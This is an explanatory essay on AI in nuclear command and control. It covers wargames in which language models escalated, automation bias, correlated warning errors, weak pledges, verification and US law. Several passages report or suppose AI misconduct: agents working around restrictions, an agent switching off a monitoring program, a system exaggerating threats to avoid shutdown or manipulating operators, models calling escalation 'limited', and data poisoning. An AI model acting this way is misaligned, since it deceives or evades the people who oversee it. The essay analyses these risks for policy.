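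All-out war was rare. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and only once, on the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident worsened an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. The mildest choice a model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 percent of actions.

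The effect of deadlines matters most for nuclear command. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game. In games with one, it used them every time and won three-quarters of the games. Officers who tested such a model in exercises without a deadline might conclude that it was cautious, then receive very different advice during a missile alert, which always has a deadline. Payne likewise recommends testing models under different time limits. He cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because no scenario was run both with and without a deadline.

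The models' explanations could also mislead someone who had to approve their advice. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign and described it as "controlled" and "strictly limited" to military targets. A president with two minutes to read a summary might find that wording reassuring. In another game, GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure could bias it towards worst-case interpretations, but such a warning doesn't guarantee that a model's recommendation has taken the weakness into account.

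The results are weaker evidence about real crises than they seem from the headline figures. Under the game's rules, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won. A model that made concessions would usually have lost territory, so the models' refusal to concede may partly have been sensible play. Some prompts also encouraged the models to take risks, for instance by telling one side that its opportunity might not come again. Payne did not have humans play the same game for comparison. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistics on every finding and that newer models might behave differently.

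In Payne's simulation, three models often ignored the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using nuclear weapons, in a game where doing so could help them win. Nazir and Imtiaz overstate this result when they write that it proved AI systems do not observe the taboo. Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The models in his experiment played leaders rather than advisers, so it did not test whether a president would follow their recommendations. It does give a reason to worry about a president who followed them without question.

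### AI and the blind spots of leaders

An AI could lead a leader to make a bad decision even if the leader rejected all its recommendations. In their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that existing systems could lead to nuclear war without escaping human control or meaning any harm. These systems could worsen people's cognitive blind spots, speed up escalation spirals, and overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis.

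One such blind spot is psychic numbing, which the psychologist Paul Slovic has studied for decades. People often care deeply about one identifiable victim but feel little more when the number of victims rises from thousands to millions. Software might add to this by presenting each nuclear strike option as a row of figures, with expected deaths in one column among many. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) lists other biases that affect nuclear leaders, including overconfidence and the illusion of validity, which is too much faith in the accuracy of one's own judgement. A leader who already believed an attack was coming could ask an AI system for supporting evidence and receive a long, fluent answer within seconds.

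The overload that Slovic and Lin describe also undermines the defence that people can always look at the information behind AI advice. If a system gives a president 40 reports and a one-page summary, the president will read the summary. The president still makes the decision, but the software has largely determined which facts the decision is based on.

The Soviet Union had a primitive version of such a system in the early 1980s. Rautenbach (2022) recounts in *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command* that about 300 operatives monitored 292 possible signs of a Western attack, from the location of nuclear warheads to whether the United States had moved its founding documents out of public display. A computer used their reports to calculate whether the Soviet Union should strike first. Soviet leaders did not strike, even during the NATO exercise Able Archer in 1983. But the designers had built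 the system to find signs of the attack they feared, so it was a poor check on that fear.

In 2020, experts at workshops held by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found it hard to believe that a state would launch a pre-emptive nuclear attack on an algorithm's forecast alone. They expected leaders to wait for tangible evidence, such as a warning from sensors. Rautenbach is less confident, because leaders may be impatient in a crisis or come to trust machines more. He also argues that waiting for the missiles to appear would defeat the purpose of a system built to predict them. His last point is persuasive, although a leader could use a forecast to move forces to safety or call the other side instead of striking first.

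Rautenbach also makes the best case against relying on people alone. Watching for missiles is tiring and mostly boring, and automation could prevent some of the near-misses that come from fatigue, bias and human error. An AI system could counter a leader's blind spots if its designers made it list the reasons a warning might be false. Slovic and Lin describe plausible ways AI could worsen human judgement, but nobody has measured how often this would happen to real leaders or whether better software would do more good than harm. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) calls bias a critical but under-addressed factor in these decisions.

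### When two warnings share one error

Even a calm and unbiased officer could badly misread an alarm without knowing how its sources are connected. The following example is illustrative, and its figures do not describe any real system. Suppose that the chance of a real attack at a given moment is 1 in 100,000. A warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks, but also raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the occasions when there is no attack. After an alarm,

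*chance that the attack is real = real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms)*

In 10 million such moments there would be 100 real attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, so the chance that any given alarm was real would be about 1 percent. An officer who knew only that the system detected 99 percent of attacks could easily believe the chance was 99 percent.

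A second sensor that had the same error rates and worked independently of the first would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms but only about 10 of the 10,000 false ones. If both sensors raised an alarm, the chance of a real attack would be about 91 percent (98 out of 108). This is why US procedures require agreement between sensors that work on different physical principles.

If one AI model processed the data from both sensors, however, an error in the model could trigger both alarms. If every false alarm came from such an error, the second alarm would add no information and the chance of a real attack would still be about 1 percent. The officer would see two confirmations either way. The sensors do not have to share all their errors for this to matter:

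| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that a common error also sends to the second | Chance that an attack is real after two alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| All | 1% |

A small amount of shared error therefore removes most of the protection. Engineers would have to show that the two channels almost never fail together, which is much harder than showing that each is accurate by itself. They could not show this from ordinary operation, because a system this reliable would produce very few double false alarms to study.

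The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If a crisis raised that chance to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm would mean about a 50 percent chance of attack instead of 1 percent. A false intelligence report like the one about the Chinese ship could raise a leader's estimate and make a false alarm much more convincing. If analysts had used the same AI model for the report and the warning, one mistake might look to the leader like two separate reasons for alarm.

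No president would do this arithmetic in a crisis, and nobody knows the true chance of an attack at any moment. But the example shows that a conscientious person can follow the procedure, wait for confirmation and still be badly wrong. Training that person to resist automation bias would not help much, because nothing on the screen would show that the two alarms had a common cause.

### What would make approval more than a formality

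An officer therefore needs at least one source of information that has not passed through the AI, and enough time to consult it. In 1979, officers could check the satellites and radars directly. A modernised system could preserve this check by showing the original sensor data on a simple display beside the AI's combined picture, and having people who have not seen the AI's conclusion staff that display. Keeping these staff separate would cost money and might look wasteful for years, since they and the AI would nearly always agree.

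Intelligence reports may have no original display to check. Shanahan wants US national security leaders to require explicit disclosure of any generative AI that analysts use in assessments supporting the development of nuclear options. An adviser could then ask whether two reports came from the same model. He also warns that a real crisis may leave no time to question how AI shaped the intelligence. Analysts would therefore have to record its use as they wrote, and their superiors would have to repeat the disclosure in every later summary.

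Nazir and Imtiaz describe a proposal called "default-to-delay", which is meant to create more time for decisions. Engineers would design the command system so that unusual or uncertain data automatically slowed the process down, whereas today such data would speed it up. This would build into the system what Petrov did by himself. The proposal suits a country that can absorb an attack and retaliate later, but it conflicts with launch on warning. A government that wanted to keep that option would have to limit the delay to a few minutes, so officers would have little opportunity to use it.

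Training should include mistakes by the machine. If the software is nearly always right, officers will almost never encounter a serious error at work, so instructors would have to plant errors in exercises without warning anyone. They would also have to include correct warnings that look suspicious, or officers might learn to reject everything unusual. The cadets' results suggest that people can learn to be better at telling good advice from bad, although training may not have been the cause. The president and the advisers who would join the emergency conference should have the same training, but none of these experiments has tested them.

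Finally, officers must be able to refuse without ruining their careers. Kahn and colleagues point out that an armed force could cause bad decisions by instructing its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who obeyed would be following orders rather than showing automation bias, so personal scepticism would not help. Commanders could protect officers by writing procedures that let anyone in the warning process report doubt as well as confirmation, and by not punishing honest refusals that turn out to be wrong. They could also record how often officers reject the planted errors in exercises. If officers accept nearly all of them, their approval would probably add little protection in a real alert.

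## Whether the pledges cover the risks specific to AI

Well-trained officers with an independent source of data would protect a country against only some of the dangers from AI. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) names three areas where military AI could raise the risk of nuclear war: the nuclear command system, the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, and forces with no nuclear role. Governments wrote their pledges mainly with the command system in mind. But a leader's decision whether to launch may depend just as much on events outside that system, such as signs that an enemy is about to destroy the country's nuclear missiles with conventional ones.

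In their 2022 statement, the three powers promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use. The Biden–Xi affirmation of 2024 covers only the decision itself. Nearly every failure described below could happen with a person present, so the question is whether having a person there would prevent any harm.

### Failures inside the model

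A trained model is most reliable on inputs that resemble the examples it was trained on. No country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so a model that warns of attacks has to be trained on test launches, exercises and simulations. A simulated attack includes only what its designers thought of. When something new happens, the model still produces an output, which may look as certain as any other.

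The reason lies in how many such models report their results. They give each category they know a raw score, then convert the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

*probability of a category = e^(score of that category) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all categories*

In an invented example, a model gives a routine test launch a score of 8 for "missile", 3 for "aircraft" and 2 for "harmless reflection". The formula converts these scores into a 99 percent probability of a missile. A reflection unlike anything in the training data might score −3, −8 and −9. The probability of a missile is again 99 percent, because the formula uses only the differences between the scores. An engineer might have seen from the low scores that the input matched none of the categories well, but the officer sees only the percentage. Engineers can add a separate alarm for unfamiliar inputs, but they can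 test it only on those they can imagine.

Older software has a version of this problem. In 1983, sunlight on clouds fooled the Soviet warning system. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that AI in early warning could still give leaders more time to calm a crisis. According to SIPRI, AI may excel at predictions based on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, but fail when it has to infer intentions from actions. This favours using AI to track objects rather than to judge whether a war has begun. However, Su and colleagues write that a government afraid of missing a stealthy attack has a reason to give AI a larger part in its warning system.

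Language models have a different weakness. They build a text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, without checking whether the result is true. As a result, they hallucinate, stating invented facts as fluently as real ones. Shaw and colleagues give the example of a legal brief that cites precedents that do not exist. A president could not check a report of an intercepted phone call as easily as a judge can look up a precedent. One expert whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed worried that AI could instantly produce a briefing so detailed and polished that a president would assume subordinates had already thought hard about it. The shortage of data on nuclear crises adds to the problem because, according to Su and colleagues, it pushes developers towards language models.

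Both kinds of model are opaque, which makes errors harder to catch and could lead officers to reject a true warning. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese security scholar cited by Su and colleagues, expects opacity in systems such as nuclear control to make people doubt the system's decisions in an emergency. More transparent software would not fully solve the problem, because people who fully understand a system's logic may still lack the time to check its output, as SIPRI notes.

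An adversary can also cause errors deliberately, either by poisoning the training data so that the model learns something false or by showing a trained model deceptive inputs, such as decoys. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment gave an example of poisoning in a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers research group. A country that expected rivals to be watching its missile tests could add misleading disturbances to the flights, so that any missile-defence model trained on the recordings would learn false patterns.

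The attacker's motives limit this danger. A nuclear power would gain nothing by tricking its rival into retaliating against an attack that never happened. It might want to hide a real attack, though, and a third party might want to start a war between two others. Chinese and American experts raised the third-party risk in a dialogue on cyber operations against command systems.

AI agents can take harmful actions as well as give bad advice. Because an agent chooses its own steps, its designers have to anticipate every shortcut they would not want it to take. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that some of their agents had worked around restrictions to finish a task. An agent assigned to keep a military network running might, for example, switch off a monitoring program that was slowing the network down. A human-control pledge is more useful against this risk than against the other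 failures, because engineers can make an agent wait for approval before each important step. But if the agent takes thousands of steps an hour, somebody has to decide which ones are important, and the person approving them may stop reading the requests.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could also make nuclear war more likely by helping one country find another's weapons. Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that fears losing this ability has reason to put its missiles on higher alert, to launch on warning, or to strike first in a crisis. A human would make each of these decisions, so none of them would break either pledge.

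Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. But David Stupples, an engineering professor at City St George's in London, expects AI, drones and new sensors to stop them from moving unseen. The German broadcaster DW reports that Chinese researchers are working towards a self-learning network that would scan the ocean in real time and adapt as submarines try to evade it.

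*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed argument that submarines will become vulnerable. Pimpale argues that cost has protected nuclear forces more than physics has. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork that makes military hardware expensive, a country with a large lead in AI could afford a dense constellation of radar and laser satellites by the mid-2030s. The radar would look for the faint wakes submarines leave on the surface, and the lasers could detect submarines as deep as 200 metres. Underwater drones would then follow each one. Pimpale admits that the radar works only in certain conditions and that the lasers need clear weather.

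Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. He examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that detection improved only when AI was used to process the sounds picked up by passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal. He calls the improvement evolutionary and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. If he is right about the sensors, Pimpale's argument about cost fails for submarines, because extra satellites don't help if they can't detect a deep, slow boat. A stronger reply to Sanchez is that AI research might produce a kind of sensor nobody has thought of, but that possibility is hard to assess. His finding also applies only to submarines that are hard to find today. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes China's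 present missile submarines as far noisier than American and Russian ones.

Mobile missiles are more exposed. Finding a truck in a large set of satellite images is a typical task for machine learning, and AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker had to search and bomb. During its June 2025 campaign against Iran, Israel said it had destroyed 120 missile launchers, about a third of the Iranian force. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves of retaliation but only tens in each later wave. This is good evidence that a modern military can hunt mobile launchers, but weak evidence that AI helps it do so. CSIS credits years of intelligence work, drones smuggled into Iran and precision weapons, and does not mention AI.

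The defender has cheap countermeasures. 80,000 Hours' guests list netting over roads, decoys, and moving at night or under cloud. The attacker also has to destroy nearly everything at once. If it had an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it would have only a 0.6 percent chance of destroying them all (0.95 to the power of 100). Even at 99 percent per launcher, that chance would be only 37 percent. In practice the chances would not be independent, since one good source inside the missile force could reveal the locations of many launchers, but the example shows why even a large improvement in tracking may not make a first strike attractive.

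CSIS modelled an American attack on China's mobile missiles in the 2030s. With the force on high alert, at most 22 launchers survived, carrying fewer than 30 working warheads. That is few for an arsenal of China's size, but enough to devastate American cities. CSIS still considers such an attack very difficult. The threat is probably greatest for smaller forces, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan. SIPRI expects larger and more varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term.

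Governments may react to the fear of such a capability long before anyone has it. Pimpale predicts larger arsenals, shorter decision times and more reliance on launch on warning. A country falling behind might also sabotage its rival's AI projects, and he thinks a direct attack on data centres would probably start a war. According to Su and colleagues, a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, has already proposed mobile land-based missiles for the United States because AI and better sensors might expose its submarines. China and Russia have similar concerns about their mobile launchers.

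### Attacks on nuclear sites and command systems

Conventional weapons with AI guidance have already hit places connected with nuclear forces. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near the centres that command Pakistan's nuclear weapons. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said it had only 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use AI to respond faster.

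In an Arms Control Association editorial, Kimball cites the strike as a case of AI-enabled targeting used against nuclear infrastructure. The evidence for AI's role is thin, since Su and colleagues' source for the missile's AI-based guidance is a Pakistani research centre. A missile with older guidance would also have left Pakistan with about half a minute to react. AI matters more if it makes such strikes accurate and cheap enough for many countries to attempt.

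Ukraine's drone attacks on Russia are better evidence for that concern. In June 2025 Ukrainian agents launched drones from civilian trucks at five Russian air bases, one of them 2,700 miles from Ukraine, and hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues report that Ukraine used AI to help its drones recognise targets and navigate, and that drones had also damaged Russian early-warning radars. A country that loses part of its warning system may think a nuclear attack is about to follow. Russia did not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so such attacks do not automatically lead to escalation, but one case is weak evidence about what would happen in another crisis. Russia had already revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024 to add drones to the aerospace attacks that might justify nuclear use.

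Sharing equipment between nuclear and conventional forces increases the danger. The United States uses the same satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear missile attacks, so an enemy that disabled one to win a conventional battle would also weaken America's ability to detect a nuclear attack. SIPRI fears that AI could help a state attack a shared satellite through its software and lead the victim to respond as if its nuclear deterrent were the target.

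Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most likely way for AI to weaken nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. An intruder might disable a warning system or delay an order while other forces searched for submarines and launchers. Pimpale thinks attackers are unlikely to take over warning systems outright, but notes that Anthropic's Mythos model can find software vulnerabilities, which attackers could use to confuse operators or make them trust the data less.

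An attacker would face serious obstacles. Nuclear command networks are probably among the best defended in any country, and some of their equipment may not be digital. An intruder who stayed in a network long enough to be useful would risk discovery, and could not test the attack on the real target without appearing to start a war. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters with the prime minister's instructions in case an attack destroys the government. Defenders also have AI, and Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon already uses it in the cybersecurity of its nuclear command system. The greater danger may be a misunderstanding, because the victim of an intrusion cannot easily tell spying from preparation for an attack.

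### False information aimed at leaders

An adversary could also deceive the people who use the command system without attacking the system itself. Shaw and colleagues' interviewees said such a campaign could aim to provoke a mistaken retaliation, make a president doubt reports of a real attack, or suggest that the country's own forces were unready or disloyal. A forged video or phone call from a trusted person could reach a leader over an ordinary phone, outside the channels the military protects. Several interviewees worried that such attacks could lead to "good decisions based on bad information".

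The launch process offers some protection against forgery. Officers have to authenticate a launch order, and a president who received an alarming call could check it with the advisers in the emergency conference. Forgery is probably more effective at slowly shaping what leaders believe about an enemy than at suddenly tricking them. The evidence for this danger is mostly expert opinion, but the concern is widespread. According to Pugwash, participants at the 2026 laureates' meeting near Rome repeatedly raised the difficulty of defining human control when AI is affecting the integrity of information.

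### A false assessment with every pledge kept

Several of these dangers could combine without anyone breaking a promise. Suppose the United States is fighting a conventional war against a nuclear-armed rival. The rival moves its mobile missiles out of their garrisons to protect them from American air strikes. An AI model that sorts satellite images labels some vehicles beside the launchers as the type that transports nuclear warheads. The model was trained on images of peacetime exercises and none of a real wartime dispersal. An analyst examines the images, cannot tell whether the label is right, and accepts it.

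The next day a language model combines this report with intercepted messages. The model writes that the rival is preparing a limited nuclear strike and cites two reports on the warhead vehicles as separate confirmation, although the second was based on the first. Another analyst improves the wording and signs the assessment. The heads of the intelligence agencies discuss the assessment for several hours and endorse it.

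The president then has a whole afternoon to decide. The United States reserves the option of using nuclear weapons first, and SIPRI observes that a state may see a pre-emptive strike as its best choice if it thinks a nuclear attack is imminent. The president questions the advisers, who agree with one another, and orders a nuclear strike on the launchers. Officers authenticate and transmit the order, and a crew carries it out. The rival, which had not planned a nuclear attack, may well launch one in response.

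A human made the decision, as Biden and Xi affirmed should happen. People took part in every action that informed and executed it, and the president had time to weigh the facts, as promised in the 2022 statement. The AI had no authority, but its first mistake determined what everyone else believed.

The scenario requires several people to miss an error that any of them might have caught. An adviser could have asked where the second report came from, or the president could have called the rival's leader. Experts at SIPRI's earlier workshops doubted that a leader would strike first on an algorithm's forecast alone. In this case, though, the president would see the agreed judgement of the intelligence agencies, with no mention of an algorithm. The newer SIPRI paper similarly predicts that military AI in general will undermine the conditions for human judgement more than it will remove people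 from the process.

### The dangers set against the two wordings

The table shows what each wording would require of a government that took it literally. "Partly" means the wording requires a person to be involved but doesn't require that person to be able to detect the problem.

| Danger | 2022 three-power statement | 2024 Biden–Xi affirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Software that decides to launch by itself | Covered | Covered |
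| Error in an unfamiliar situation | Partly | Not covered |
| Confident false statement in a briefing | Partly | Not covered |
| Answer that nobody can explain | Partly | Not covered |
| Poisoned data or deceptive inputs | Partly | Not covered |
| Agent that exceeds its instructions | Partly, for critical actions | Partly, if the agent would start a nuclear attack |
| AI-assisted tracking of submarines and mobile missiles | Not covered | Not covered |
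| AI-guided conventional strike on a nuclear-related site | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI-aided cyberattack on a rival's command system | Not covered | Not covered |
| Fabricated information that reaches a leader | Partly, if it passes through official assessments | Not covered |

Read generously, the 2024 promise of human control might also imply a promise to keep the human properly informed, since someone who acts on false information does not really control the outcome. Campaigners could press for this reading, but neither the United States nor China has said it shares it. It would also extend the promise beyond who makes the decision to the quality of everything that person reads.

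The 2022 wording clearly covers failures inside the command system better, because it requires a person at each critical point, even if that person cannot always check the AI's work.

Neither wording addresses the dangers of attacks on another country's forces. A state could accept the limits on how it uses its own nuclear weapons and still hunt for a rival's submarines, bomb its radars or break into its networks. Pakistan made a related complaint when it abstained on resolution 80/23, saying the resolution overlooked risks outside the command system. The proposals by Kahl, Sisson and Jiang would begin to cover cyberattacks. Tracking would be much harder to limit, because the satellites that find missile launchers are also used for ordinary intelligence work. Pimpale suggests a treaty that caps satellite constellations, missile interceptors or the computing power for military research, but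 he sees little reason for the country in the lead to sign it.

Defenders of the pledges can fairly say that nobody meant one sentence to settle all this. If the United States had insisted on adding submarines and cyber operations in 2024, there might have been no affirmation. The gaps are therefore a poor argument against the pledges, but they are a reason not to describe the pledges as an answer to AI's effect on nuclear risk.

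### Loss of control over advanced AI

Some researchers fear that people could become unable to correct or shut down an advanced AI system that acted against human intentions. This danger does not fit easily into the table, because the pledges are based on the assumption that humans will keep deciding how much authority AI has.

Arms-control groups have mostly treated loss of control as worsening their existing concerns. In September 2026 Kimball wrote for the Arms Control Association that AI and nuclear war "can no longer be understood or governed in isolation". He quoted a July warning from leading technologists that "they could be close to automating AI research", which might produce systems beyond human understanding or control. He expected self-improving and agentic systems to add to the risk of catastrophe, but he proposed the same remedies he recommends against ordinary AI errors, such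 as firebreaks. The laureates who met near Rome went further, calling for slowing the AI race as well as the nuclear one, according to the headline of Clarke's report.

Shaw and colleagues, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, chose to focus on how adversaries might use AI rather than on how AI might come to control nuclear weapons. They still list misalignment among AI's known failings, which they say includes a tool that refuses to turn itself off or tries to manipulate the people who told it to. Winter-Levy observes that AI experts generally know little about nuclear deterrence and that nuclear experts do not always follow the latest AI. Catherine Murphy makes a similar point in *Two Black Boxes*, after taking nuclear policy specialists to meet AI developers in Silicon Valley. Her employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, runs one project on AI in nuclear command and another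 on AI that improves itself.

One view is that keeping AI out of launch systems is enough protection. A program with no connection to the weapons cannot fire them, however capable it is, and American weapons need both valid codes and a crew. This is a strong argument against the common fear that a machine will seize the missiles. Engineers can enforce a physical separation without solving the much harder problem of making an advanced AI system trustworthy, so the separation is worth having even if developers misjudge the system's goals.

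The opposing view is that a capable AI system would not need the codes, because it could mislead the people who have them. If it had access to the right networks, it could use all the methods that Shaw and colleagues attribute to hostile governments, including forged messages, corrupted data and persuasive briefings. The crews would then carry out a genuine order from a deceived president, without any breach of the pledges or of the separation between AI and the weapons.

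This second route would also be difficult, because the system would have to deceive several advisers as well as the president, perhaps while independent sensors contradicted it. It is unclear why an AI system would want a nuclear war, which would probably destroy the power stations and data centres it runs on. But a system might cause a war without wanting one, for instance by exaggerating a threat to keep its operators from switching it off. Slovic and Lin argue that existing AI could lead to nuclear war without any evil intent, and their argument applies at least as much to more capable systems.

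Keeping AI out of the launch system is therefore necessary, but an AI could still deceive the people who decide whether to launch. To reduce that risk, governments would need many of the protections they need against ordinary false information, such as original sensor data and direct contact with the other side. They would also need to avoid relying on a single model across their intelligence agencies, since a misaligned one could slant most of the assessments a president received in the same direction.

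## Whether a pledge can be enforced or checked

Other governments could not easily tell whether a state was keeping its pledge. Lin doubts that anyone could verify an agreement on AI in nuclear command, and no nuclear-armed state is known to have offered to let a rival inspect its command systems. A government's own laws and officials may still make it keep its pledge, and rivals can exchange some information without inspections.

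### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Arms-control inspectors mostly count things. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines in port. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged lists of their missiles, bombers and launchers, and each could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year to check the lists. Either side would have had to build and hide many very large objects to cheat on a scale that mattered.

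Inspectors have nothing to count when a pledge covers software. A program that ranks strike options could run on the same kind of server as one that schedules maintenance, and the servers would look identical from outside. A state could also keep a second copy in a building that inspectors never visit. Within minutes, technicians could remove a step that requires human approval, so an inspection would prove little about whether that step was still in place the next day.

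Cryptography could help with a small part of checking a pledge. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint, that almost certainly changes if the file does. Inspectors could record the fingerprint of an approved program and later check that the machine still ran the same file. However, they would have to trust the machine that reported the fingerprint, and they would learn nothing about other machines. The fingerprint also doesn't show what the program does. Inspectors could read the instructions of a rule-based program, but they could not tell from a large trained model's file how the model would respond to an unfamiliar warning.

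Inspection would also expose weaknesses. Counting missiles does not teach an inspector how to disable them, but tracing how a launch order gets approved would reveal which communication links carry it, how long each step takes and where an attacker could interrupt it. Even complete access to the software would not show whether the officers who approve its output ever examine it.

A current dispute over nuclear testing shows how hard verification can be even for a physical event. The United States accuses China of setting off a 10-ton nuclear explosion in June 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The test-ban treaty's worldwide monitoring network is designed to detect explosions of about a kiloton, a hundred times larger, and six years later the two governments still disagree about what happened. A pledge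 to keep humans in control of launch decisions could be broken by a software update, which would produce no seismic signal.

Perry World House is a little more hopeful, because much AI comes from private companies and some of its standards and tests are already public. Governments could refer to these in an agreement without discussing secret programmes. Two states could, for instance, agree that any model used for missile warning must first pass a published test with deceptive data. Their promise would be more precise, but neither state could check that the other had kept it. Promises about hardware are easier to check. One example is the ban on nuclear-armed drones that Depp and Scharre want the United States to adopt, since an aircraft without a cockpit is at least visible.

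### What American law requires

Congress came closest to a binding rule in 2023, when Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues introduced a bill to ban federal spending on an automated launch. The U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) applied to any autonomous weapons system "not subject to meaningful human control". It also covered systems that select targets for nuclear weapons, according to *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Members of both parties backed the bill in the House. Fox News reported that Markey also offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The bill itself lapsed, and AGORA lists it as defunct.

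A funding ban can be enforced, because American officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has withheld can be prosecuted. But the bill's title describes a ban on using money "to launch a nuclear weapon", and a breach would be discovered only once the missiles were in flight. A ban on buying or installing a system that can launch without human control would apply earlier, and auditors could find the contract before any launch.

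In December 2024, Congress passed a much softer provision, section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025. AGORA records that its title begins with "Sense of Congress", the usual label for an opinion without legal force, though the section also contains a statement of policy. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the main sentence, under which the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the functioning of weapons systems, through the validation of messages from command authorities, or by weakening the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions. The Center for AI Policy describes this as a directive to keep nuclear weapons under meaningful human control, but the sentence doesn't use the phrase "meaningful human control".

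Section 1638 covers what happens to an order but not the warnings and assessments that come before it. The executive branch's promises also cover "informing" the president, which makes them broader in the respect that matters most for AI.

| Text | Legal force | Warning and advice | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Policy of one administration | Human in the loop for "critical" actions | Human in the loop for "critical" actions |
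| Markey's bill, 2023 | Would have banned spending, but lapsed | Only the selection of targets | "Meaningful human control" |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Statement of policy in a statute | Not mentioned | "Positive human actions" and valid messages |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Policy of one administration | Human in the loop | Human in the loop |

The gap seems to have been deliberate. Encode, a campaign group that says it helped to develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the final authorisation. Encode calls it the first US policy on AI in nuclear command, but a national security memorandum from two months earlier already contained an explicit prohibition, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* noted at the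 time. The framework issued with that memorandum barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop that the 2022 review had promised. A later president can withdraw such an instruction without Congress, whereas section 1638 remains law until Congress changes it.

Courts are unlikely to enforce section 1638, because it gives nobody a specific duty or a right to sue. It is more useful inside the government, where a Pentagon lawyer can cite it against a proposed design and a congressional committee can ask how a new system complies.

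Congress has since added reporting rules for military AI in general. Section 1061 of the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days whenever it waives its directive on autonomous weapons (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The notice must be unclassified and must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Congress could require a similar notice for every exception to the human-in-the-loop policy. This would give the public some evidence of whether the promise was being kept, without requiring the Pentagon to publish any designs.

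Another part of the act, section 1533, orders a standard assessment of the Pentagon's major AI systems by January 2028. It counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful and consequential systems may have fewer users than that. Software for the emergency conference that advises the president would probably fall below that threshold, because so few people take part. The act also created a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI, including guardrails for human decision-making. The committee's report is due at the end of January 2027. By the end of June 2026, no public document showed whether the committee had met.

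The drafts of the 2027 act go further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's text that stresses human judgement and responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee would extend the autonomous-weapons directive to mission planning and target selection (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). If this applied to nuclear plans, it would cover the options that staff prepare years before a crisis, which section 1638 does not. The legislative tracker PolicyRisk mentions using AI to decide a nuclear launch in its summary of one Senate defence bill, S. 4784. Congress was still working on the act in early December.

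### Contracts with AI companies

The armed forces buy their most capable language models from private companies, which could in principle refuse to allow the models to be used in nuclear decisions. The companies' ordinary terms don't prohibit this use. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models to develop weapons, including nuclear ones, but that rule doesn't cover a staff officer who asks for a summary of enemy missile movements.

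In February 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had a public dispute over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to keep limits on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. The weapons limit would presumably rule out a model that launched missiles by itself, but not one that assessed a warning for a general. At about the same time, OpenAI published an extract from its own Pentagon agreement. The extract allowed all lawful uses, but said the model would not take over high-stakes decisions that law or policy already reserved for a person.

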